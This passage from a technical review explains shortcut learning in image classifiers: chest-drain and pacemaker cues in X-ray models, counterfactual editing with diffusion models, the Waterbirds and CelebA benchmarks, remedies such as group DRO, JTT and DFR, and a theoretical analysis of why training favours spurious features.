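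| Network | AUC, drain agrees with label | AUC, drain conflicts with label |
|---|---:|---:|
| DenseNet, fully trained on the task | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| MedSigLIP, pretrained and frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained and frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 |

An AUC of 0.23 is far worse than guessing. It means DenseNet usually scored patients with a drain and no pneumothorax higher than patients with an untreated pneumothorax. The test sets had only 100 images in all, but the gaps are large.

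DenseNet had still learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain have a pneumothorax. A score of 0.75 for such a patient then reflects only the drain, and the adjustment turns it into 0.5. If the figure for patients without a drain is 25%, a score of 0.6 for one of them is strong evidence of disease and becomes 0.82. With this kind of adjustment, DenseNet's AUC was 0.73 on both kinds of image. The network resembles the waterbird classifier that gave the background so much weight that the bird's body could never change the answer. The adjustment requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain.

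*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports only a small gap for a simple classifier trained on the features of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports. The classifier's AUC on the NIH images was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But for patients without a pneumothorax, the drain labels came from another network and were unreliable. Of five images the researchers inspected, three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Such errors mix the two groups and could hide part of a real difference.

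### What an external test can establish

As with the Camelyon17 tissue slides, a fall in accuracy at a new hospital shows that performance doesn't transfer, but not which cue the model used. In Zech and colleagues' data, most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, whereas curators labelled Indiana's images by hand. Changes in the severity of cases affect AUC at a single hospital, though changes in prevalence alone don't.

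A model can also pass an external test while using a shortcut. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains would do well on many external collections. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that such a model could fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so shortcuts based on these cues could also keep working there.

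An external test is more informative if researchers separately score the images that lack the suspected cue. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, did this for pneumothorax classifiers that an AI coding agent built. After a clinician warned about drains, the agent trained a drain detector, used its output to balance the training data and penalized the classifier for encoding drains. A measure of the classifier's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. For images without drains, AUC rose from 0.873 to 0.963 in the public VinDr-CXR collection and from 0.701 to 0.898 in a set from Nagoya, Japan. Because these images contain no drains, the gains are better evidence that the classifier learned the disease than a higher overall score would be.

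Comparing patients with and without drains doesn't fully isolate the effect of the drain, because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, an untreated pneumothorax may be harder to see. A stronger design keeps the patient the same and changes only the cue.

### Adding and removing a pacemaker

DeGrave and colleagues could cut and paste a side marker, but a pacemaker or drain overlaps the patient's anatomy. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, edit such cues with a diffusion model. They call the edited image a counterfactual because it is meant to show how the same X-ray would have looked without the device, or with it. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

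1. The researchers train a diffusion model on X-rays and a separate classifier to detect the cue, such as a pacemaker.
2. The program adds noise to an X-ray until much of the detail is gone.
3. The diffusion model removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the cue classifier steers the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original.
4. In the second half of the steps, the program finds the region that differs most from the original and restores everything outside it.
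5. The diagnostic classifier under test scores the original and the edited image. The difference measures its reliance on the cue.

The cue classifier in step 3 works poorly on noisy images, so it needs an estimate of the clean one. An earlier method, DiME, ran the whole remaining denoising process at every step to get it. FastDiME calculates the estimate directly:

x̄ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε̄) / √ᾱₜ

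Here xₜ is the noisy image, ε̄ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise in it, and ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as more noise is added. This and the other changes cut the time for 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

The diffusion model only edited the images. The classifiers being tested were ordinary discriminative networks, unlike the generative classifiers that other researchers have tried on medical scans.

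To check that the method detects shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which a cue was correlated with disease to a known degree. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert, with pacemakers as the cue, and another was to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images, with drains as the cue. They selected training images so that 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the cue, compared with 0%, 25% or 50% of the negative cases. They then edited a balanced test set, removing the cue from images that had it and adding it to those that didn't. The last three columns show changes in the predicted probability of disease.

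| Cue | Positives with cue in training | AUC, same mix as training | AUC, balanced test set | Average size of change | Cue removed | Cue added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
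| Drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| Drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The edits changed the predictions more when the correlation in training was stronger. The same was true for rulers in skin lesion photographs and for smiles in a task of judging age from faces.

The average size of the change is a poor measure by itself. Pacemaker edits moved the predictions by 0.12 even for the classifier trained on balanced data, which had no reason to use pacemakers. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the editing itself probably caused them. The direction of the change distinguishes the classifiers better. On average, removing the pacemaker lowered the prediction by 0.14 for the classifier trained at 75% but hardly changed it for the balanced one.

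Editing the image can miss a shortcut. One classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 once drains no longer predicted the disease, yet removing drains from the images lowered its prediction by only 0.04. The edits may have been too weak, since they changed the drain detector's output by only 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers. A small change in the diagnosis after editing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier doesn't use drains.

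### When the edit changes more than the cue

The main weakness of editing images is that the edit may also alter signs of the disease. A diffusion model trained on hospital images may have learned that pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together, so it might shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. The classifier's lower score for an enlarged heart would then be correct.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and take two precautions. They train the cue classifier only on patients with the disease, so it can't learn to treat the disease as part of the cue, and they restore the image outside the edited region. The classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data had an AUC of 0.73 on the original images and 0.74 on the edited ones, so the edits left most of what it used to recognize the disease. For the skin lesions, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.81, which suggests the edits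 did some damage. Weng and colleagues also show photographs in which an attempt to remove a smile changed other parts of the face.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, apply three more formal checks to their own editing model, RadCF. A request for no change should return the same image, and reversing an edit should restore the original. Separate classifiers should find that the chosen attribute has changed and the others have not. When RadCF changed the direction from which an X-ray appeared to be taken, the classifiers confirmed the new direction in 99.6% of cases and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. For fluid around the lungs, they matched the original label in only 72.6%. Either the edits disturbed signs of fluid or the classifier often misjudged them, and this check doesn't show which.

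Researchers can also edit X-rays to test whether a classifier uses one disease as a cue for another. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray, and its results suggest that leading models trained to detect many conditions may take such shortcuts.

In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) edit values inside the classifier instead of the image's pixels. They trained a classifier to detect Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. A causal generative model then removed information about an attribute from the activations in the classifier's penultimate layer, the numbers it uses to compute its answer. This suits attributes such as sex, race or site, which have no single location in a scan.

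Removing the site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by only 0.004. The researchers conclude that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex. The test goes further than Zech and colleagues' hospital detector, which showed only that a network could recognize the hospital. But if patients at some sites had more advanced disease, removing the site could also remove real signs of Parkinson's, and part of the 0.09 drop would not come from a shortcut.

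## Waterbirds and CelebA: measuring accuracy by group

Researchers using hospital archives first have to guess which cue a classifier uses, then find or edit images to test the guess. Comparing training methods is easier on a dataset where they already know the cue and have it labeled for every image. Waterbirds and CelebA are common choices, and recent papers such as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still use both. Each dataset has four groups, and researchers rank methods mainly by worst-group accuracy.

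### Where the groups come from

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds from two existing image collections. They cut birds out of photographs in the first, which includes an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto photographs from the second, each showing an ocean, a lake or one of two kinds of forest. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, which is water for waterbirds and forest for landbirds.

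The photographs in CelebA come with a list of attributes for each person. Blond hair and gender are correlated in the dataset, but nobody arranged this deliberately. *SAGE* (2026) gives the group sizes for both datasets. Researchers use the validation set, a part of the data, to choose settings such as how long to train.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
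| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, half of each class is on the wrong background, so that there are enough minority examples to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues compute an in-distribution average by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

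Guessing the label from the spurious feature alone works well in Waterbirds but not in CelebA. In Waterbirds, guessing from the background is right 95% of the time. In CelebA, calling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, because most of the women aren't blond. Always answering "not blond" would be right 85% of the time. Gender still helps in uncertain cases, since 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men.

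### Accuracy under ordinary training

Sagawa and colleagues started from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained it further with ERM until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, with at least 99.9% accuracy even in the worst group. Its average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but its worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The network classified the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, but it had not learned a rule that worked for new ones.

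*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports ERM accuracy for every group. On Waterbirds, accuracy was about 73% for both minority groups and above 96% for both majority groups, which is the pattern a background shortcut would produce. The CelebA results are less clear. Accuracy was 47.2% for blond men, but it was also lower for blond women (89.1%) than for non-blond women (95.1%) and non-blond men (99.3%). The network misclassified blond people at a higher rate than non-blond people in both sexes, and the difference was larger for men.

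### Three remedies and the labels they need

The first remedy is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Instead of the overall average loss, it minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) × Σ ℓ(θ; x, y), summed over the examples in group g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g for the number of examples in group g and ℓ for the loss on one example. The version that Sagawa and colleagues used gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

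1. Pick a group at random, draw a training picture from it and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on that picture, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

The method increases the weight of groups with high losses, so those groups influence the network more. It requires a group label for every training picture, and the researchers also used group labels in the validation set to choose settings.

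Group DRO alone raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalizing large parameters much more than usual or by stopping training early. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. Because small groups are easier to overfit, they also added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size, which raised the Waterbirds result to 90.5%.

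The groups given to group DRO don't have to match the spurious feature exactly. In one test on CelebA, the team replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, does not need group labels for the training set. It trains a network with ERM for a limited number of passes, then trains a second network on the full set, with each picture the first network got wrong repeated many times. Only 1.2% of the pictures in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds on land. The first network got 87.5% of these wrong, and they made up 19% of its errors.

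JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the training examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough to keep worst-group accuracy at about 87%, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took an ordinary ERM network and replaced only its last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), fits the new layer by logistic regression on data with equal numbers from each group. They took these data from the validation set, so on Waterbirds a balanced set had at most 133 pictures per group. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

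The idea came from an experiment that replaced the backgrounds of test pictures with plain grey. An ERM network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary pictures and 93.7% on the grey-background ones. For another network, trained without any minority examples, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had features that could identify the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

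The table compares the methods using ERM and JTT figures from Liu and colleagues, group DRO figures from Sagawa and colleagues, and DFR figures from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst | CelebA average | CelebA worst |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | Validation, to choose settings | 97.3 | 72.6 | 95.6 | 47.2 |
| JTT | Validation, to choose settings | 93.3 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
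| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DFR | Validation, to train the last layer | 94.2 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 88.3 |

All three remedies reduce average accuracy somewhat. The difference between group DRO and DFR on CelebA is too small to matter, about one picture out of the 180 of blond men in the test set. DFR has an advantage over JTT that the table doesn't show, because it trains on the balanced validation pictures, while JTT uses them only to choose settings.

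Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data as well and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy while remaining susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

### Recent methods that generate the missing pictures

Some newer methods use image generators to add minority examples. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, to each group's training pictures. They generated 5,000 images per group, kept the best three quarters and trained a ResNet-50 on them. They then retrained its last layer on the real data, with equal numbers from each class. The best version reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds.

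That is below the 92.9% that DFR reached in 2022, although Basu and colleagues used the same settings for all their datasets. They report a large advantage over group DRO when 99.9% of the training pictures belong to majority groups, because group DRO then has very few minority examples to give weight to, while a generator can make more. But the generator can have the same bias as the data. When the researchers prompted the original Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land, it often generated pictures with water.

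*DDB*, by Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, keeps the background of a real picture and repaints only the bird. The program selects the training pictures on which an ERM network has the lowest loss, since these are mostly majority examples. It finds the bird's outline, replaces a waterbird with a landbird or the reverse, and discards poor results before retraining the network. The paper reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods across several benchmarks. The method doesn't need group labels for the training pictures, but someone has to tell the program which object is the core feature.

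### Pretraining

Published worst-group accuracies for ERM on Waterbirds range from 6.7% to 76.5%, even with the same model, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The lowest comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who stopped training after one pass through the data. A new method can therefore look good because it is compared with a weak ERM baseline.

Such differences arise partly from what the network learned before it saw the dataset. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on it doesn't have to learn what birds look like from the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They also varied the pretraining of ViT-B, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows ViT-B's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with group labels available.

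| Pretraining data | Number of images | ERM | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 69.9 | 87.2 |
| SWAG, Instagram pictures with hashtags | 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, pictures with captions | 400 million | 40.4 | 78.2 |
| LAION-2B, pictures with captions | 2.3 billion | 39.6 | 75.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse pretraining datasets seem to help. The first three rows fit this, but the two networks trained on captions did worst, despite training on hundreds of millions of pictures or more. The prediction task used in pretraining may matter as much as the number of pictures. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K instead of the smaller ImageNet-1K lowered ERM's score from 76.5% to 74.5%.

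A comparison on balanced CelebA data suggests that pretraining matters less there. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-10, apparently from scratch, since they varied its width, which standard pretrained weights don't allow. Kirichenko and colleagues list a result for a pretrained ResNet-50. Both networks were trained with ERM on subsets with equal numbers of examples from each group.

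| ERM on balanced CelebA subsets | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|
| ResNet-10, apparently from scratch | 84.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 85.6 |

The networks differ in size and the teams chose their own settings, so the small gap is only a rough guide. It also can't be applied to Waterbirds, because a balanced subset of Waterbirds has only 224 pictures, compared with about 5,500 for CelebA. That is very few for a network trained from scratch. A pretrained network trained on such a subset scored 89.1%.

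The gap also doesn't show how well ERM performs when trained from scratch on the full, skewed training sets. The fair baseline for a diffusion classifier trained from scratch is an ERM network also trained from scratch, not the fully trained, pretrained ResNet-50s that reach 60% to 77% on Waterbirds.

DFR can also work without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two-part images. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the core feature, such as a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, networks given a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. With a perfect correlation, this still worked when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or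 truck. So without pretraining, a network may not learn a hard core feature if the training data has no exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### Choosing a model

Researchers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one that does best on the validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are lower than those of ERM with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy.

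Yang and colleagues compared selection rules across many training methods against an ideal rule that picks the model version with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by average accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 7.2 percentage points below the ideal rule's on Waterbirds and 18.6 points below on CelebA. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, the lower of the accuracies on the two labels, reduced these gaps to 0.8 and 5.0 points.

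Worst-class accuracy can be computed without group labels. It probably works here because the smallest group in each dataset also belongs to the rarer class. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond and 23% of the birds in Waterbirds are waterbirds, so a network that seldom predicts the rarer class can still have high average accuracy. If the worst group belonged to a large class, its errors would lower that class's accuracy less.

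### Balancing the classes

Balancing the classes can raise worst-group accuracy without any information about the spurious feature. The next table gives results from SubpopBench with no group labels in the training or validation set. Methods that normally balance groups balanced the two classes instead.

| Method | Waterbirds worst | CelebA worst |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 |
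| Sampling the classes equally | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Group DRO on classes | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| DFR on classes | 89.0 | 73.7 |

On CelebA, sampling blond and non-blond people equally raised worst-group accuracy by 16.5 points, about half the gap between ERM and group DRO, which reached 88.9% with full group labels. Much of ERM's failure on blond men therefore comes from the rarity of blond hair, and only part of it can be due to gender. JTT, which did well with labelled validation data, scored lower than ERM.

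The benchmark's design may explain DFR's high score of 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. DFR normally retrains on validation pictures, and in Waterbirds' validation set half of each class is on the wrong background, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. CelebA's validation set is as skewed as its training set, and DFR did no better than equal sampling there.

Yang and colleagues also separated the effect of balancing on the features from its effect on the last layer. On datasets where spurious correlations were the main problem, balancing the data for the last layer raised the result by 8.1 points on average, while balancing it for the features lowered it by 0.3. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' findings. But when some attributes were simply rare, balancing the last layer gave no improvement, and when the test set contained attributes missing from training,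 neither kind of balancing helped.

### Why larger networks can do worse

Larger networks usually have higher average accuracy, but a 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues found that they can also do worse on minority groups, even when training gives every group equal weight. On CelebA, the team varied the width of the ResNet-10. On Waterbirds, they trained models on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed pretrained network. The table gives worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

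| Dataset and model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, largest networks | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 combinations | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, models large enough to fit all training data | 0 | 42.4 at best |

A large model can memorize the minority examples and use the shortcut for everything else. A small model can't, so it can lower the loss on those examples only by learning a rule that works for them. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every model size.

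Sagawa and colleagues argue that a model learns whichever rule requires less memorizing. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples belong to minority groups, and the core feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for 20% of all examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize 600. In a simplified linear model, the team proved that training favours the solution with the smallest weights and that memorizing requires larger weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples for the spurious rule, but with the total number of examples for the core rule.

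This explains why discarding data can help. If the two minority groups have 150 examples each, a subset balanced across all four groups has 600. The spurious rule is now wrong for 300 of them and the core rule for 120, so a model that uses the core feature has fewer examples to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on such a subset (3.4% of the data) had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with equal group weights. Average error was about 11% for both.

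The explanation assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that networks might also avoid an accurate core feature because it is more complex. In simulations, larger models no longer did worse when the groups were the same size or when the spurious feature carried little information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends the theory to ERM without extra weight for minority groups and proves that relying on a spurious correlation can lower in-distribution test error.

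### Criticisms of the benchmark

In Waterbirds, the label and the spurious feature are unusually strongly correlated. Yang and colleagues measured this association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Waterbirds scored 0.87, CelebA scored 0.31, and none of the other datasets they measured exceeded 0.41. A method that works well on Waterbirds may have little effect on datasets where the correlation is weaker and rare labels or rare attributes cause more of the errors.

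The birds may also be too easy to separate from their backgrounds. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether distances between images in a pretrained network's feature space could identify minority examples. The distances helped somewhat on Waterbirds and more on coloured digits, but were close to random guessing on three more realistic datasets. The researchers attribute the difference to the simple features of Waterbirds and the coloured digits.

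Sagawa and colleagues warned in 2019 that the balanced validation set makes it easier to choose settings than it would be in practice. A validation set split at random from the training data would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group reliably.

A classifier with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false positives. Yang and colleagues found that as worst-group accuracy rises, worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, tends to fall. Given the ERM accuracies that Liu and colleagues report for men and CelebA's training proportions, about 58% of the men an ERM model labels "blond" would be blond. If a classifier were right for 89% of blond men and 89% of non-blond men, that share would drop to 14%, because non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1.

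## Gaussian data: what each training objective prefers

Comparisons on photographs don't isolate the effect of the training objective. A network may rely on the background in Waterbirds because of its training objective, its architecture or what it learned in pretraining. With artificial data, researchers choose the features and can calculate the best possible answer. Li and colleagues used such data to explain why a generative classifier might avoid a shortcut. *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) used similar data and got the opposite result.

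In Li and colleagues' data, the label y is −1 or +1, and each example has three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean y and variance σ², written N(y, σ²).
- The spurious feature equals yB with probability ρ = 0.9 and −yB otherwise, where B sets its size.
- The remaining features are noise, drawn from N(0, σ²_noise) whatever the label.

Majority examples make up 90% of the data. In the main experiment σ is 0.15, so the core values lie close to −1 and +1, and their sign alone classifies almost every example correctly.

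### With unlimited data, the objective makes no difference

A discriminative classifier learns a model q(y|x) by minimizing the log loss, −log q(y|x). With unlimited data, its average loss is

E[−log q(y|x)] = H(y|x) + E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x))]

The first term, the entropy, measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known, and it doesn't depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the true distribution and is zero only when the two are equal. The sum is therefore smallest when q(y|x) = p(y|x), as long as the model can represent p(y|x).

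The same argument applies to a generative classifier. Its average loss is H(x|y) plus the divergence between p(x|y) and q(x|y), so the loss is lowest when q(x|y) = p(x|y). Bayes' rule then gives p(y|x) again. Any difference between the two classifiers must come from limited data, a model that cannot represent the true distribution, or an optimizer that stops before reaching the minimum.

When the generative model is wrong, the discriminative classifier has the advantage with unlimited data, as Ng and Jordan found. In the case of logistic regression and naive Bayes, this is because both produce linear classifiers and discriminative training picks the best one. Their proof assumes that training directly minimizes the number of errors, which logistic regression doesn't do in practice.

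### How much the spurious feature should count

For the Gaussian data, the exact logarithm of the odds is

log [p(+1|x) / p(−1|x)] = 2·x_core/σ² + (x_spu/B)·log(ρ/(1 − ρ))

The noise features cancel out. The spurious feature adds or subtracts log 9, about 2.2, whatever the value of B. A typical core value of +1 adds 2/σ², which is 88.9 when σ is 0.15 and 5.6 when σ is 0.6. Since the formula is a weighted sum of the features, logistic regression can represent it exactly.

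Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the generative classifier in Li and colleagues' experiment, models each class as a Gaussian, even though the spurious feature takes only two values. With B = 1, the feature's mean is 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 in both. LDA's weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₊₁ − μ₋₁), where μ₊₁ and μ₋₁ are the class means and Σ is their shared covariance matrix. The spurious feature therefore gets a weight of 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4.

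This is twice the correct value. LDA treats the spurious feature as evidence of 85 to 1, when the true odds are 9 to 1. The error grows with the correlation. At 95%, the proportion of Waterbirds images whose background matches the bird, LDA would give the feature a weight of 9.5 instead of 2.9.

When σ is 0.15, the mistake has no practical effect because 88.9 is so much larger than either 2.2 or 4.4. When σ is 0.6, it lowers accuracy on minority examples. A minority example with the label +1 has a spurious feature of −1, so LDA classifies it correctly only if 5.6 times its core value exceeds 4.4, which requires a core value above 0.8. The core value has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so this happens 63% of the time. The exact rule requires a core value above only 0.4, so it is right 84% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent for σ = 0.6 and unlimited data.

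| Rule | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Core feature only | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Exact p(y\|x) | 99.0 | 84.3 | 97.5 |
| LDA | 99.9 | 63.1 | 96.2 |

The exact rule has the highest average accuracy but does 11 points worse on the minority than a rule that ignores the spurious feature. When the core feature is noisy, a classifier has to give up some in-distribution accuracy to avoid the shortcut altogether, and neither training objective encourages this.

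### Gradients that fade on fitted examples

At σ = 0.15, the exact rule hardly uses the spurious feature, so logistic regression with unlimited data would ignore it almost completely. With limited data, several properties of the training favour the shortcut.

One is the shape of the log loss. Let m be the margin, the log-odds that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, where the classifier gives both labels equal probability, and falls to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

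Suppose logistic regression has learned the correct weight for the spurious feature but nothing about the core feature. Each majority example then pulls with strength 0.1 and each minority example with strength 0.9. Weighted by their shares of the data, the total pull towards the core feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. Half of this comes from the minority examples, and that half disappears if the classifier memorizes them by their noise features.

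*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, because frequent features use up the gradient that rarer ones need. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a small network that classifies points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

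The Mila team also proved a version of the effect. If s₁ is the strength of the stronger of two features and z₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening one feature makes the network respond less to the other. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their parameters, and two features whose effects on the training examples overlap. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. In the analysis, this lets the network learn each feature independently of the others.

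A generative classifier's loss measures how well the model predicts an example's features. This loss does not fade in the same way, because the model still has features to predict after it labels the example correctly. Li and colleagues later looked for this difference in the gradients of text classifiers.

### Margins that exploit noise

Fading gradients slow learning of the core feature, but they don't explain why logistic regression would still prefer the shortcut after very long training. When a linear rule can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights of logistic regression keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

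That preference alone doesn't produce a shortcut. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) starts with data that have only two features, a core feature equal to y and a spurious feature equal to ±B. Majority examples require w_core + B·w_spu ≥ 1, and minority examples require w_core − B·w_spu ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are w_core = 1 and w_spu = 0, however rare the minority examples are.

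Real data behave differently because examples vary. When Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, larger training sets needed larger weights. It therefore takes smaller weights to fit the few minority examples through core features than to fit the whole dataset that way. A cheaper solution is to use the spurious feature for the majority and add just enough weight on the core features to correct the minority. The researchers call this a geometric skew. They proved that with B = 1, the weight on the spurious feature is at least

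1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖)

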